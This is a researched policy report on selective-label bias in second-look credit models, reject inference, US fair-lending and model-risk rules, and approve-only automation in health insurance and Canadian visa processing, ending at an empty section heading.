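Much of the research on selective labels concerns bail. A judge who keeps a defendant in jail before trial never learns whether that person would have returned to court. In *The Selective Labels Problem* (2017), Lakkaraju and colleagues addressed this with a method they call contraction, which uses differences in leniency between judges. It starts with the defendants whom the most lenient judges released. A model then chooses which of them to detain, until the overall detention rate matches that of a stricter judge. The outcomes of everyone the model would still release are on record, so a researcher can compare them with the stricter judge's results. Kleinberg and colleagues (2018) used similar comparisons to assess a model for bail decisions. These comparisons are fair only if the judges receive similar cases.

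Contraction can show what would have happened if a lenient judge had released fewer people, but not what would have happened if a strict judge had released more. Silent scoring has the same limit, because it can only show which existing loans the lender might have been better off not making.

An automated lender also can't compare lenient judges with strict ones, because it applies the same cut-offs to everyone. The closest substitute is to look at loans it made when its cut-offs were lower. If it approved applicants with second scores of 50 or more last year and requires 55 this year, last year's loans show how people who scored between 50 and 55 repaid. They don't show how anyone below 50 would have repaid, and last year could be a poor guide if the economy has changed.

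### Inferring how refused applicants would have repaid

Credit analysts have tried for decades to estimate how refused applicants would have performed, using methods known as "reject inference". *Fighting Sampling Bias* (Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues, 2024) describes the main ones. In the simplest, the lender trains a model on its borrowers, scores the people it refused, and uses a cutoff score to label each of them a good or bad risk. It then adds these predicted outcomes to its training data and trains a new model. If the original model was wrong about refused applicants, the new one will learn the same mistakes from the labels.

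A method called parcelling lets the lender assume that refused applicants are riskier than borrowers with similar scores. Suppose borrowers in some score band default at a rate of 10%, and the lender believes that refused applicants in the same band are 50% more likely to default. It would label 15% of those applicants as defaulters. The extra five percentage points come entirely from the lender's belief, and its loan records can't confirm them.

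Another approach is to reweight the borrowers, counting those who resemble refused applicants more heavily. This needs two conditions, which *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) also relies on to get a single estimate instead of a range:

- **Missing at random.** Among people with the same recorded characteristics, those who got loans and those who didn't would repay at the same rate.
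- **Overlap.** People with any given set of characteristics had some chance of approval and some chance of refusal.

A loan officer who turns people down for reasons not recorded in the file breaks the missing-at-random condition. A fully automated two-model lender does well on this condition if it keeps every input and records each change to its rules. But it fails the overlap condition, because nobody below both cut-offs had any chance of a loan, so the lender has no borrowers like them to reweight. It can only assume that the patterns it sees among borrowers also hold for people outside their range.

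Real data come close to this failure even where the rules are less strict. Bücker (2026), in *The price of a weak shadow variable*, re-examined 9,780 applications to a German bank, which had accepted 4,000. The bank approved 63.4% of existing customers who applied but only 6.5% of new ones. Reweighting therefore made some borrowers stand for many applicants, in one case 307, and the weighted sample contained about as much information as 342 applications. In LendingClub's 2014 data, the lowest credit score among funded loans was 662, and 66% of declined applications had scores below that.

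Bücker mainly describes a way to avoid relying on the missing-at-random condition. It requires a "shadow variable", a characteristic that predicts repayment but had no direct influence on who got a loan. If borrowers have this characteristic more often than otherwise similar applicants, the lender must have been selecting on something else connected with repayment, and the size of the gap shows how strongly.

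Such a variable is hard to find. An earlier study of the German data, co-written by Bücker, used the number of months applicants had lived at their current address. This had no detectable effect on acceptance, but it turned out to have almost no connection with repayment either. The study estimated that, other things being equal, the odds of acceptance were 939 times as high for someone who would repay as for someone who would default. On re-examination, the data were compatible with any figure from 1.6 to about 630,000.

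Bücker proves that if a lender chooses its model to predict default as well as possible, the model will use any characteristic that helps, and a characteristic the model uses can't serve as a shadow variable. One exception is a pattern that the model is too simple to represent, such as a threshold or an interaction between two inputs. A conventional primary model would leave some of these patterns unused. But a machine-learning second look is designed to find them, so a lender that adds a second look probably loses some of its potential shadow variables.

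Analysts can also estimate a range instead of a single value. Bücker assumed that, among applicants with the same recorded characteristics, those who would repay were at most 1.65 times as likely to get a loan as those who would default. For the bank's existing customers, a model trained on accepted borrowers had nine statistically significant coefficients. Under this assumption, only the coefficient for applicants in the credit bureau's lowest class still had a clear direction. The other eight apparent effects could have come from the way the bank selected its borrowers.

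Some studies instead use a proxy. Blattner and Nelson, for example, used how refused applicants repaid other lenders. This is real evidence, but only about people who found credit somewhere. Applicants with thin credit files who were declined twice may have no other debts to examine.

### Whether reject inference works

The best test of these methods is a sample of loans that a lender approved at random, including loans to people it would normally refuse. Kozodoi and colleagues had such a sample from a company that makes small consumer loans. They found that their own version of reject inference, which labels only selected refused applicants, beat the alternatives. Even so, they concluded that reject inference has only "modest potential" to improve a scoring model.

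They found more benefit in correcting how lenders test their models. A lender that tests a model only on past borrowers will overestimate its accuracy, because those borrowers exclude the applicants who looked riskiest. This is a particular problem for second looks. FinRegLab describes tests on unseen borrowers from a later period as the gold standard for detecting a model that has fitted its training data too closely. But such a test can still leave out everyone the lender refused in that later period.

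Kozodoi and colleagues' correction starts with an estimate of how likely each refused applicant was to default. It uses those estimates to simulate outcomes for the refused applicants many times, and measures the model's performance on them and the borrowers together. In their data, using the corrected test to decide how many applicants to accept raised profit by about 8%. The result depends on the starting estimates, but the method at least requires the lender to make them explicit.

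Researchers still disagree about reject inference. *Reject Inference*, a 2025 conference abstract, reports that some attribute any gains to pure chance, while others consider the method good practice with moderate benefits. A newer technique, in *Balancing Performance and Reject Inclusion* (2025), screens out refused applicants who look unusual and labels only those it can classify with confidence. This is sensible, but it makes the technique least helpful for applicants who differ most from the lender's borrowers.

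*Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* (D'Amour, 2025), a commentary on new evaluation methods, describes the underlying difficulty as using data collected under the same system that people want to improve. Better statistics can make the most of those data, but to learn about the twice-declined applicants, the lender would need to lend to some of them, such as by approving a small number at random.

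### Retraining on the new loans

Second-look loans eventually become training data. FinRegLab reports that some banks periodically re-estimate their models with new observations, though usually less often for underwriting than for marketing or fraud detection. Many also define in advance which updates can skip the full validation they require for a new model. Even a routine update can go wrong when it includes second-look loans, because they come from a very unusual selection of people.

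Suppose the lender retrains its primary model on all its loans. In the example, these now include loans to 100 borrowers who failed that model, 15% of whom defaulted. If all 400 applicants who failed had received loans, 42.5% would have defaulted. If many of the 100 had short credit histories and healthy bank balances, and the primary model doesn't use bank data, the retrained model may assign little risk to a short credit history. It could then approve people with short histories and poor bank records. The second model would have rejected them, but they would never reach it because they would already have passed the primary model.

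The lender could avoid this by giving the primary model the bank data too, but it would then need that data for ordinary applicants as well. It could instead leave second-look loans out of the model's training, though it would give up much of what it learned by making them.

Retraining the second model on its own approvals causes a different problem. Suppose the model refuses nearly everyone with recent overdrafts. Few of the borrowers it approves will then have any, so a new version trained only on those borrowers can't learn that overdrafts matter. It may ignore overdrafts and start approving people the old version was right to refuse.

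Retraining is also more likely to correct estimates of risk that are too low than estimates that are too high. Suppose a model estimates that taxi drivers default at a rate of 5% and seasonal farm workers at 15%, when the true rates are the other way round. The lender approves the drivers, loses money on them, and starts refusing them after it retrains the model. It keeps refusing the farm workers too, because it has made them no loans that could show the estimate was wrong. Its default rate has improved, so the update looks like a success, although the model is still wrong about the farm workers.

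*Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) formalizes this loop. In each round, the decision-maker publishes a model, the population may change in response, and the decision-maker observes outcomes only for people who score above the threshold. Each version of the model therefore affects both who applies and whose repayment data can be used to train the next version.

Reject inference doesn't reliably break the loop. Scarone and Baeza-Yates (2026), whose work Bücker discusses, found that repeatedly retraining a model with reject inference can raise its accuracy while its recall falls sharply. In lending, recall is usually the share of defaulters that the model correctly identifies. If 5% of borrowers default, a model that predicts that everyone will repay is 95% accurate but has a recall of zero.

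The safest available option is probably to train the second model on every loan for which the lender has that model's inputs, including silently scored loans. Some farm workers will have passed the primary model, and their repayments would give the lender at least some evidence that its estimate was too high. The lender should also record which version of each model approved each loan, because otherwise it can't later work out why some kinds of borrower are missing from the data.

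### Errors that nobody reports

Lenders also learn about mistakes from applicants. An applicant who is refused because of another person's overdrafts may recognise the error when she reads the notice, and she has a good reason to report it. If the lender's data supplier had instead credited her account with another person's salary, she might get a loan she can't afford. She would receive no notice listing "regular income" as a reason for the approval, so she may not know about the mistake. If she does, she could lose the loan by reporting it.

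This difference affects what the lender fixes. Suppose a faulty data feed leaves out deposits for 20 declined applicants and doubles them for another 20. If the notices mention low deposits, a few people from the first group may complain within weeks, and the lender can restore their missing deposits. It won't find the doubled deposits unless it looks further. A lender that corrects only the errors people report will gradually be left with errors that favour approval.

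The strength of this effect depends on how many refused applicants check their records after a notice and get something corrected. Lenders could measure this by counting how many refusals lead to a dispute, and how many of those disputes lead to an approval.

A lender usually discovers a mistaken approval only if the borrower stops paying. On a loan with monthly payments, someone who never pays becomes 90 days late about four months after borrowing, and many defaulters pay for a while first. The new banks in Shaffer's study likewise looked safe in their first year. A lender may use a faulty data feed for a year or more before the problem shows up in the default rate.

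Even then, the lender can't tell from a default what caused it. Of the 15 second-look borrowers who default in the example, two might have got their loans because of a data error, while the others lost their jobs or were always poor risks. With a simple scorecard, the lender could see which inputs had raised each borrower's score above the cut-off and check those against the original records. With an opaque model, it wouldn't know which of several hundred inputs to check. When a borrower repays in spite of an error, nothing prompts the lender to look for it.

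Second looks draw few complaints by design, so banks should be careful about treating a lack of complaints as evidence that the model works. A bank could instead check the input data for a random sample of second-look approvals against pay slips, bank statements and credit files soon after making the loans. This would find errors that favoured the borrower without waiting for a default, but it would not show whether the model had drawn the right conclusion from correct data.

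A lender can identify false approvals from defaults, and refused applicants can report errors that led to false denials. Neither source of feedback works for an applicant whom both models decline if her notice gives only the primary model's reasons. She can't report an error in data she doesn't know the lender used against her, and the lender has no repayment record to show that it was wrong about her.

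## Who answers for a wrong approval?

Lenders rarely have to explain an approval, but they can still be liable for one. A borrower who should never have got a mortgage can sue over it, and a bank that relies on a bad model can get into trouble with its supervisor. The ban on discrimination also covers approvals. How much these duties restrain a second-look lender depends on what it lends, whether it is a bank, and a change the CFPB made to Regulation B in 2026.

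### Affordability rules for mortgages and cards

Regulation Z, the CFPB's rule under the Truth in Lending Act, requires lenders to determine reasonably and in good faith that a borrower can repay before making most home loans. The lender must consider eight factors, including income or assets, employment, other debts, credit history and the monthly payment. It must also verify the information it relies on, using reasonably reliable records such as payslips or bank statements. The rule covers both banks and non-banks.

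An accurate score doesn't satisfy this rule. If a second-look model gave an applicant a 98% chance of repaying, the lender would still have to document her income and compare it with her debts, but it wouldn't have to explain the score. The lender can check affordability separately and let the opaque model choose among the applicants who pass, so it will have the evidence it needs in the loan file. Opacity becomes a problem only if the lender has no other evidence that the borrower could afford the loan.

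Lenders usually make "qualified mortgages", which have limits on fees, price and risky features and are legally presumed to be affordable. For a typical first mortgage, the borrower can't challenge this presumption if the annual percentage rate is less than 1.5 percentage points above the market average. Otherwise she can, and at 2.25 points above the average the loan generally stops qualifying. A lender that charges second-look borrowers more may therefore lose legal protection on the approvals it is least sure about.

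A borrower can sue for a violation within three years and may recover the finance charges and fees she has paid. If someone tries to foreclose later, she can use the violation to reduce what she owes, even if an investor has bought the loan. This gives her a reason to question the approval, though probably only once she is in difficulty.

The credit card rule is weaker. Before opening an account or raising a limit, the issuer must consider whether the customer can make the required *minimum* payments, given her income or assets and her existing debts. Suppose a card has a $2,000 limit, charges 2% interest a month, and requires a monthly payment of that interest plus 1% of the balance. A customer who used the whole limit would have to pay $60 in the first month, of which only $20 would reduce her debt. She could pass the test and still take many years to pay off the card if she made only the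 minimum payments.

Card issuers need written policies for this assessment, but they can generally rely on the income an applicant states. They can also estimate income with a model that is "empirically derived, demonstrably and statistically sound". An opaque model could meet that standard, because the issuer has to show that the estimates are reasonable but doesn't have to explain how the model produced each one.

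Regulation Z has no comparable rule for ordinary car loans or unsecured personal loans. A lender that approves someone for a personal loan she can't afford may therefore break no federal affordability rule. The lender's commercial interest in avoiding defaults doesn't always protect the borrower, because a lender can profit from an unaffordable loan if it collects enough interest and fees before the default.

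State consumer protection law can hold lenders responsible for some wrong approvals. In *Commonwealth v. Fremont Investment & Loan* (2008), the highest court in Massachusetts upheld an order restricting foreclosures on mortgages that the lender should have recognised were likely to fail. The court considered it probably unfair to make such loans, even though no specific rule had banned them at the time. In 2023 the CFPB and New York's attorney general brought a similar complaint against Credit Acceptance, a car lender, alleging that it profited from loans many borrowers could not afford. The CFPB withdrew from the case in 2025.

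### Supervision of bank models

Bank supervisors care about whether a model works, regardless of what it decides. Their main guidance used to be a 2011 document from the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks. Banks and their service providers relied on it heavily, according to Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026). The two agencies and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced it on 17 April 2026.

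The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the bulletin announcing the change, defines a model as a complex quantitative method that uses statistical, economic or financial theories to turn input data into estimates. A machine-learning credit score fits this definition. The guidance does not cover generative AI or AI agents, so a bank that used a language model to judge declined applicants' bank statements would have less guidance to follow. The agencies also withdrew the OCC's 1997 guidance on examining credit scoring models.

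Under the new guidance, a bank should still validate a model by checking whether its design and data suit its purpose, known as conceptual soundness, and by comparing its predictions with actual outcomes. The comparison is fairly easy with an opaque model, although in a second-look program the outcomes come only from applicants the bank approved. Conceptual soundness is harder to establish if nobody can tell why the model favours some applicants. The bank can still examine the training data and test how the model responds to changed inputs, which may be enough for a small program.

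The guidance is a weak source of accountability. The OCC states that the guidance sets no enforceable standards and that banks will not face supervisory criticism for failing to follow it. KPMG's *Model Risk Management* adds that supervisors will instead criticize a bank when insufficient risk management is linked to unsafe or unsound practices or violations of law. A bank with a poorly tested second-look model may therefore hear nothing from its supervisor until the model has caused some other problem.

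The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) says the new text is most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and the agencies expect it to be most useful for models that support significant business lines. A large bank could reasonably give a second-look model less attention than its primary model because the second-look model handles fewer loans, even though its errors are harder to trace.

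In November 2026 the OCC gave its examiners a separate framework for AI, which it calls "super intelligence" after the wording of a recent executive order. Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) lists credit decisions among the uses the framework covers. Banks may classify each use by the consequences of failure, considering factors such as explainability and reversibility. The OCC also acknowledges in the framework that opacity can make it harder to explain an outcome or detect a violation.

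A mistaken approval can be harder to reverse than a mistaken refusal. A bank can reconsider a refusal the next day, but once it has paid out a loan, the borrower may have spent the money. This is a reason for caution about classifying approve-only use as low risk, which a bank might do because the model refuses nobody. The framework doesn't create enforceable requirements, but *US bank regulator issues first-ever AI guidance for examiners* (Schroeder, 2026) reports that banks typically follow such guidance closely.

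None of this guidance applies directly to lenders that aren't banks. It can affect them indirectly, because it covers models that banks buy from vendors. The Federal Reserve also looks at banks' relationships with financial technology firms, as Federal Reserve governor Michael Barr explained in a conference interview, NCRC's *Michael Barr* (2026). He argued there that similar risks should get similar regulation whoever takes them. A non-bank that funds its own loans can avoid this indirect scrutiny. Barr has also said that cuts to the CFPB have weakened oversight of non-banks, according to American Banker's *Fed's Barr*.

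| Type of credit | Federal affordability rule | Fair Housing Act applies |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary home-purchase mortgage | Ability to repay, with verified information | Yes |
| Credit card | Ability to make minimum payments | Generally no |
| Car loan | None of general application | No |
| Unsecured personal loan | None of general application | Only for uses such as home improvement |

ECOA's ban on discrimination covers all four types of credit, from banks and non-banks alike.

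### How unequal approvals become unequal refusals

ECOA prohibits discrimination based on race, colour, religion, national origin, sex, marital status, age, receipt of public assistance or the exercise of certain consumer rights. A second-look program can produce very different results for two groups even if the primary model treats them identically, as these invented figures show.

| | Group A | Group B |
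|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Declined by the primary model | 400 | 400 |
| Declined, but would repay | 300 | 300 |
| Second-look approvals | 160 | 80 |
| Defaults among second-look approvals | 8 | 4 |
| Twice-declined applicants | 240 | 320 |
| Twice-declined, but would have repaid | 148 | 224 |

Before the lender introduced the second look, it refused 40% of each group. It now refuses 24% of group A and 32% of group B. It has not changed the primary model or its cut-off, so everyone it still refuses would have been refused before, and the gap comes entirely from the second model's approvals. Perhaps the second model relies on regular bank deposits, and more people in group B are paid in cash.

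At the second look, group B's approval rate is only half of group A's, but the usual warning signs would not reveal this. Second-look borrowers in both groups default at a rate of 5%, so the lender's losses look the same. If the lender's notices give only the primary model's reasons, refused applicants in both groups could get identical explanations. An overall comparison could also look acceptable, because group B's final approval rate of 68% is 89% of group A's 76%, and a rule of thumb borrowed from employment law treats a ratio below 80% as a warning.

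Mortgage lenders generally collect applicants' race and sex, so they can make this comparison directly. For most other credit, Regulation B generally forbids lenders from asking about race, so they have to estimate it from information such as names and addresses. The estimates can be wrong for individuals but can still reveal a large gap between groups.

As with Fannie Mae's cash-flow results, a gap alone doesn't prove discrimination. In the invented example, however, both groups contain the same number of declined applicants who would repay, and the second model is worse at finding them in group B.

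### Treatment and impact

Disparate treatment, one of two kinds of discrimination that lawyers distinguish, means treating people differently because of a protected trait. A lender would do this if it gave only men a second look, or if its staff chose who got one and favoured white applicants. Running the second model automatically on every declined applicant removes this risk.

Disparate impact means using a neutral practice that disadvantages a protected group without adequate justification. Under the usual test, a challenger first shows that the practice causes an unequal effect. The lender can then defend the practice by showing that it serves a legitimate business need, such as predicting default. The challenger can still win by showing that a less discriminatory alternative would meet that need.

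An opaque model is well suited to this test because the lender can carry it out without explaining individual decisions. The lender can compare the groups' approval rates, measure how well the model predicts repayment, and train other versions to see whether one is equally accurate with a smaller gap between the groups. In the example, it might find that adding records of cash income raised group B's approvals without increasing defaults.

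Disparate treatment is much harder to detect in an opaque model. A model that never receives an applicant's race can still combine other inputs into a proxy for it. If nobody chose the proxy or knows it is there, a challenger will have trouble proving that the lender intended to discriminate. Showing that the lender knew a practice had unequal effects usually isn't enough to prove intent either. Holding a lender responsible for an opaque model's approvals therefore depended heavily on the disparate-impact test, which the CFPB has removed from Regulation B.

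### The CFPB's 2026 rule

The CFPB's final rule, published on 22 April 2026, took effect on 21 July. Regulation B now provides that ECOA does not apply an "effects test" (disparate impact). A neutral criterion that works as a proxy for a protected trait can still violate the rule, but only if the lender designed or applied it intending to advantage or disadvantage people because of that trait. A proxy that a second-look model found on its own would not clearly meet that condition.

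The CFPB bases its position mainly on the statute's text. WBK's *CFPB Adopts Final Amendments to ECOA Regulations* summarises the argument that ECOA lacks language found in some other anti-discrimination laws. According to Winthrop & Weinstine's *CFPB Finalizes Rule to Eliminate Disparate Impact from Regulation B*, the CFPB also notes that the Supreme Court has not recognised disparate-impact claims under every such law. The CFPB decided that it did not need to consider ECOA's purpose because it had already settled on what it considered the best reading.

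The National Consumer Law Center's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections* links the change to an April 2025 executive order directing agencies to eliminate disparate impact from their guidance, rules and enforcement. Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul* reports that the CFPB received about 64,500 comments, most of them opposed, and adopted the rule as proposed.

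The National Fair Housing Alliance's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026) makes the critics' fullest case, arguing that ECOA's ban on discrimination "on the basis of" a protected trait covers effects as well as intentions. The Supreme Court used those words in *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), the employment case that established disparate impact, and the Senate committee cited *Griggs* when Congress expanded ECOA in 1976. Regulation B recognised the effects test from 1977. Congress considered bills in 1995 and 1997 that would have limited ECOA to intentional discrimination, but passed neither.

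The history supports the critics, although failed bills are weak evidence of what an earlier Congress meant. ECOA's text is harder for them to rely on. When the Supreme Court accepted disparate-impact claims under the Fair Housing Act in 2015, it relied partly on wording about making housing "otherwise" unavailable, which focuses on a practice's consequences. ECOA has no equivalent phrase. According to Consumer Finance Monitor, a blog for financial lawyers, it is quite possible that the Court's conservative majority would side with the CFPB.

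The alliance also argues that credit models can "bake in" past discrimination, and that the CFPB itself acknowledges its changes are likely to increase discrimination. Two of the four plaintiffs are consultancies that test lending models for bias, and they say lenders have used their services less or stopped using them since the rule. They have a financial interest in saying so, but the claim is plausible, because a lender has less reason to pay for a test it thinks federal law no longer requires.

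Another part of the rule makes it harder to correct a gap directly. ECOA allows special purpose credit programs for groups with particular needs, but the CFPB has restricted those run by for-profit lenders. A bank that found the gap in the example would take a serious legal risk if it gave group B a lower second cut-off. Retraining the model on better data for everyone would be safer.

### The lawsuits

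The alliance and its co-plaintiffs sued in the federal court in Washington, DC, on 27 May 2026. According to Consumer Finance Monitor, they did not ask for a preliminary injunction, so the rule took effect as planned. Both sides agreed to seek a decision without a trial, with written arguments ending on 12 January 2027. The losing side will probably appeal.

The National Urban League and the Massachusetts Association of Community Development Corporations brought a second case in Massachusetts on 29 October. They too are challenging the removal of disparate impact and the limits on special purpose programs (Rouzer, 2026, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*).

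An applicant can still sue a lender and argue that ECOA covers disparate impact, whatever Regulation B now says. Since 2024 the Supreme Court has required judges to interpret statutes themselves instead of deferring to an agency's reading. Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* describes it as unclear whether courts will agree with the CFPB. But ECOA protects lenders that follow an official CFPB rule in good faith, even if a court later finds the rule invalid. A second-look lender could try to use this defence for decisions it made while the rule was in force, so a win for plaintiffs in 2027 might do little for people refused in 2026.

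### Housing law, state law and enforcement

The Fair Housing Act still allows disparate-impact claims about home loans, because the Supreme Court's 2015 decision does not depend on Regulation B. Under that decision, a statistical gap isn't enough, and the challenger must show that a particular policy caused it. In a two-model system, the lender's records could help the challenger do this, since they show how many people in each group failed the primary model and how many of them the second model then approved. Age is not a protected trait under the act, so an older applicant would have to rely on another law.

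State law can apply to other kinds of credit. The *Multistate Guidance on Antidiscrimination Protections* from the Massachusetts Attorney General's Office, issued jointly by 14 attorneys general, maintains that disparate-impact protections remain enforceable and that federal agencies cannot rewrite state law. The attorneys general of California, New York and Illinois are among the 14, so a national lender would find the guidance hard to ignore. But the guidance creates no new rights, and a lender's exposure will depend on how each state's law treats credit, which Colorado's disclosure law will not settle.

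In July 2025 the student lender Earnest agreed to pay $2.5 million in a settlement with the Massachusetts attorney general (Massachusetts Attorney General's Office, *AG Campbell Announces $2.5 Million Settlement With Student Loan Lender*, 2025). The attorney general alleged that Earnest had failed to reduce the risk that its AI underwriting would harm Black, Hispanic and non-citizen applicants. *AG reaches settlement with student loan firm for $2.5M* (ABA Banking Journal, 2025) describes a three-stage process in which "knockout rules" rejected some applicants early.

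DLA Piper's *State action targets use of biased AI underwriting models* (2025) notes that Earnest used its models to set loan terms and prices as well as to refuse applicants, so people who got loans could have been harmed too. The attorney general objected to one input, the average default rate at an applicant's college, which could count against a reliable borrower because of where she had studied. The settlement requires Earnest to maintain a detailed system for governing its models. Because Earnest settled, no court ruled on the allegations. No public enforcement action appears to have been based on unequal approvals in a second-look program.

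An input that looks helpful can raise the same concern. Barr's speech on AI and financial stability on 16 November 2026 also covered risks to consumers, according to Reuters' *Fed’s Barr warns on AI risks to financial system* (2026). PYMNTS's *Fed’s AI Warning Puts Banks’ Credit Denials Under Scrutiny* (2026), covering the warning, singles out rent and employment records, which can act as proxies for unfair lending. If one group is more likely to rent from landlords who keep no usable records, a second look based on rent history can leave more of that group refused. The CFPB's new rule would treat this as discrimination only if the lender had intended it, but a state that applies an effects test could ask the lender to justify the result.

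## What has approve-only automation done outside lending?

Health insurers, immigration departments and benefits agencies also use models that can approve a request but can't refuse it. They usually use these models to speed up approvals and leave the remaining cases to human reviewers. But the model still determines which cases those reviewers see, and this can affect refusals, as systems in the US, Canada and the Netherlands show.

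### EviCore and the approval threshold

US health insurers often require prior authorization, which means a doctor must get approval before the insurer will pay for a scan, an operation or another costly treatment. Many insurers outsource this work, and the largest contractor is EviCore, a Cigna subsidiary that handles requests for about 100 million people. In 2024 ProPublica and the Capitol Forum published an investigation of EviCore based on internal documents, corporate data and dozens of interviews, including with former employees.

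A doctor's office enters details of the request, and EviCore's algorithm, which some insiders call "the dial", scores the request by its chance of approval. The algorithm either approves the request immediately or sends it to nurses and doctors who apply the company's medical guidelines. Only a doctor can issue a final denial. ProPublica does not report whether these reviewers see the score.

Five former employees said EviCore could adjust the algorithm to send more requests for review. It could review only requests that scored below 75% if it wanted fewer denials, or everything below 95% if it wanted more. These invented figures for 1,000 requests show why raising the threshold leads to more denials.

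| Score | Requests | Number reviewers would refuse |
|---|---|---|
| 95% or more | 500 | 10 |
| 75% to 94% | 300 | 30 |
| Below 75% | 200 | 80 |

When the threshold rises from 75% to 95%, reviewers see 500 requests instead of 200 and refuse 110 instead of 80. Refusals rise by more than a third, although no reviewer has become stricter. Reviewers even look more lenient, because the share of cases they refuse falls from 40% to 22%. Raising the threshold increases refusals unless reviewers would approve every extra case they see.

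More reviews could also catch more unnecessary treatment. Suppose 280 of the 300 requests in the middle band are medically justified. If reviewers wrongly refuse 5% of these and correctly refuse 80% of the other 20, they will make 14 wrong refusals and 16 right ones. Nearly half of the extra refusals would be mistakes, even though the reviewers decided 94% of the 300 cases correctly.

Cigna, replying for EviCore, told ProPublica that the company used algorithms "ONLY to accelerate approval of appropriate care" and reduce the burden on doctors. In the example, reviewers would refuse 120 of the 1,000 requests if they checked them all by hand, so using the model with either threshold reduces refusals. But a patient whose request scored 90% might reasonably compare the higher threshold with the lower one, under which the model would have approved the request. EviCore also might not pay people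 to check every request if it had no model.

EviCore has a financial reason to choose a high threshold. Under some contracts, it takes responsibility for paying claims and keeps some or all of the savings if spending falls below an agreed amount. Former employees said EviCore sometimes adjusted the algorithm without its clients' knowledge when it wasn't saving them enough, and approved more requests when doctors or employers complained. One said that Aetna and Cigna had asked for "high touch" plans, which send more cases to reviewers. Cigna did not respond to questions about this. Aetna did not answer directly, but said it never automated denials based on medical necessity.

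Cigna also said that the teams that develop the algorithms and deal with clients work separately from the reviewers. According to EviCore, reviewers rely only on its guidelines and apply them the same way for every client. Even if all of this is true, the threshold would still affect the number of refusals, because it changes how many requests the reviewers see.

The reviewers may also have little time to correct the model. Gail Miller, a doctor who worked for EviCore in 2018, said her supervisor required her to decide at least 15 cases an hour, often outside her specialty.

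EviCore has fully or partly refused almost 20% of requests in Arkansas since 2021, compared with about 7% in Medicare Advantage plans (private plans for older and disabled people) in 2022. This is weak evidence about how the approval threshold affects refusals, because EviCore specialises in expensive procedures that insurers may have more reason to question. A better test would compare refusals before and after a known change in the threshold.

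Refusal rates also leave out requests that doctors stop making. In Vermont's public insurance program, cardiology requests to EviCore fell 38% in a little over a year. The company says such declines happen because doctors make fewer inappropriate requests, while doctors say the process discourages legitimate ones.

### Laws on who may refuse care

Dave Jones, a former California insurance commissioner, told ProPublica that arbitrary changes in the number of manual reviews didn't appear to violate any standards. He was more troubled by payments that depend on reducing claims, because they might prevent the objective evaluation the law requires.

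Since January 2025, California has barred insurers from using AI to deny, delay or modify care on grounds of medical necessity, and requires a licensed clinician to make those decisions. Arizona and Texas passed their own restrictions in 2025. EviCore already leaves denials to doctors, so a rule about who may deny care would change little for the company. California's ban on delay might affect it more, since sending a request to a reviewer delays it, but a regulator could treat that delay as an ordinary part of human review.

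Federal rules for Medicare Advantage also require a physician or another suitable health professional to review a denial based on medical necessity. Guidance from 2024 lets insurers use algorithms as long as they base each decision on the individual patient's circumstances. In June 2025 the government announced a pilot called WISeR, which would bring AI-assisted prior authorization to traditional Medicare in six states from January 2026. As with EviCore's system, only clinicians could refuse requests, but the government planned to pay the contractors a share of the savings, which gave them a similar financial incentive.

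Regulators can also examine the refusals. In 2024, Connecticut fined EviCore $16,000 after finding more than 77 violations in 196 files. Such inspections can reveal careless or unsupported decisions, but not how many refused requests would have been approved automatically at a lower threshold.

### Canada's visitor visas

Visitors to Canada must be eligible, for example by having a genuine reason to visit and enough money, and admissible, which covers matters such as criminal records and security. For routine applications from abroad, the immigration department (IRCC) uses a model to approve eligibility only. An officer then assesses admissibility and makes the final decision, according to IRCC's *Uses of technology across the department*. However, the system for electronic travel authorizations, which many visitors need instead of a visa, gives some applicants final approval without an officer.

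Meurrens Law's *Artificial Intelligence and Canadian Immigration*, which draws on records the government released, describes how the department built its first model, for applications from China. Officers in Beijing wrote one set of rules from statistics, trends and experience. Software then searched past applications for combinations of characteristics that reliably led to the same decision, and turned them into more rules. The software used a decision tree, which takes each application through a series of either-or questions to a single end point. This system is much less opaque than a model with hundreds of interacting inputs, because the department can identify the rule that led to an approval.

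The software learned from officers' decisions, not from whether visitors later obeyed the terms of their visas. If officers had been too strict with one group of applicants, the software would have found few reliable patterns of approval for that group. Applicants in the group would have been less likely to get fast approval, even though the software refused nobody.

Meurrens Law reports that the system sorted applications into risk tiers, automatically approving the lowest tier and sending the medium and high tiers to officers. Meurrens Law also suggests that officers who know an application's tier might be swayed by it. The department trains them to avoid this, but an officer who sees that the model has not approved someone's eligibility can already infer that the case wasn't straightforward.

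The department could test whether the tier influences officers by hiding it from a random selection of them and checking whether they refuse fewer of the same kinds of applications than officers who see it. Comparing refusal rates between the tiers would not settle the question, because the model is supposed to send officers the harder cases.

Immigration, Refugees and Citizenship Canada (IRCC) offers some protection against both mistaken approvals and mistaken refusals. In 2022, it announced that officers could overturn the model's eligibility findings, and it rated the system's impact as moderate. It has also objected to media and academic articles it considered inaccurate, including some claiming that the technology replaces officers (*Advanced Data Analytics to Sort and Help Process Temporary Resident Visa Applications*, 2022).

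Applicants refused by a person may still not get a useful explanation. Applicants and lawyers complain of generic refusal letters, which they often connect with Chinook, a separate spreadsheet tool that lets officers view many applications at once and generate refusal notes. Chinook includes an instruction for officers to write their own note if the generated one doesn't match their reasons, and the department says the tool is not AI and makes no decisions. A generic letter is therefore poor evidence that the visa model affected a case.

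*Is This Not Enough?* (Das, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) compares the government's published assessment of the visa model with applicants' discussions on Reddit. It found that the government's disclosures did not make the decisions understandable to applicants, so people tried to work out the criteria by comparing cases. It also argues that such assessments do not adequately capture the harm caused by waiting. Reddit users may be more frustrated or better informed than other applicants, and the study did not measure whether the model caused more refusals.

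In *Luk v. Canada* (2024), the Federal Court held that using algorithms or AI to process applications does not automatically breach procedural fairness. An applicant would need to show what went wrong in their own case, which is difficult if they can't tell whether the model affected it.

### The Dutch benefits model

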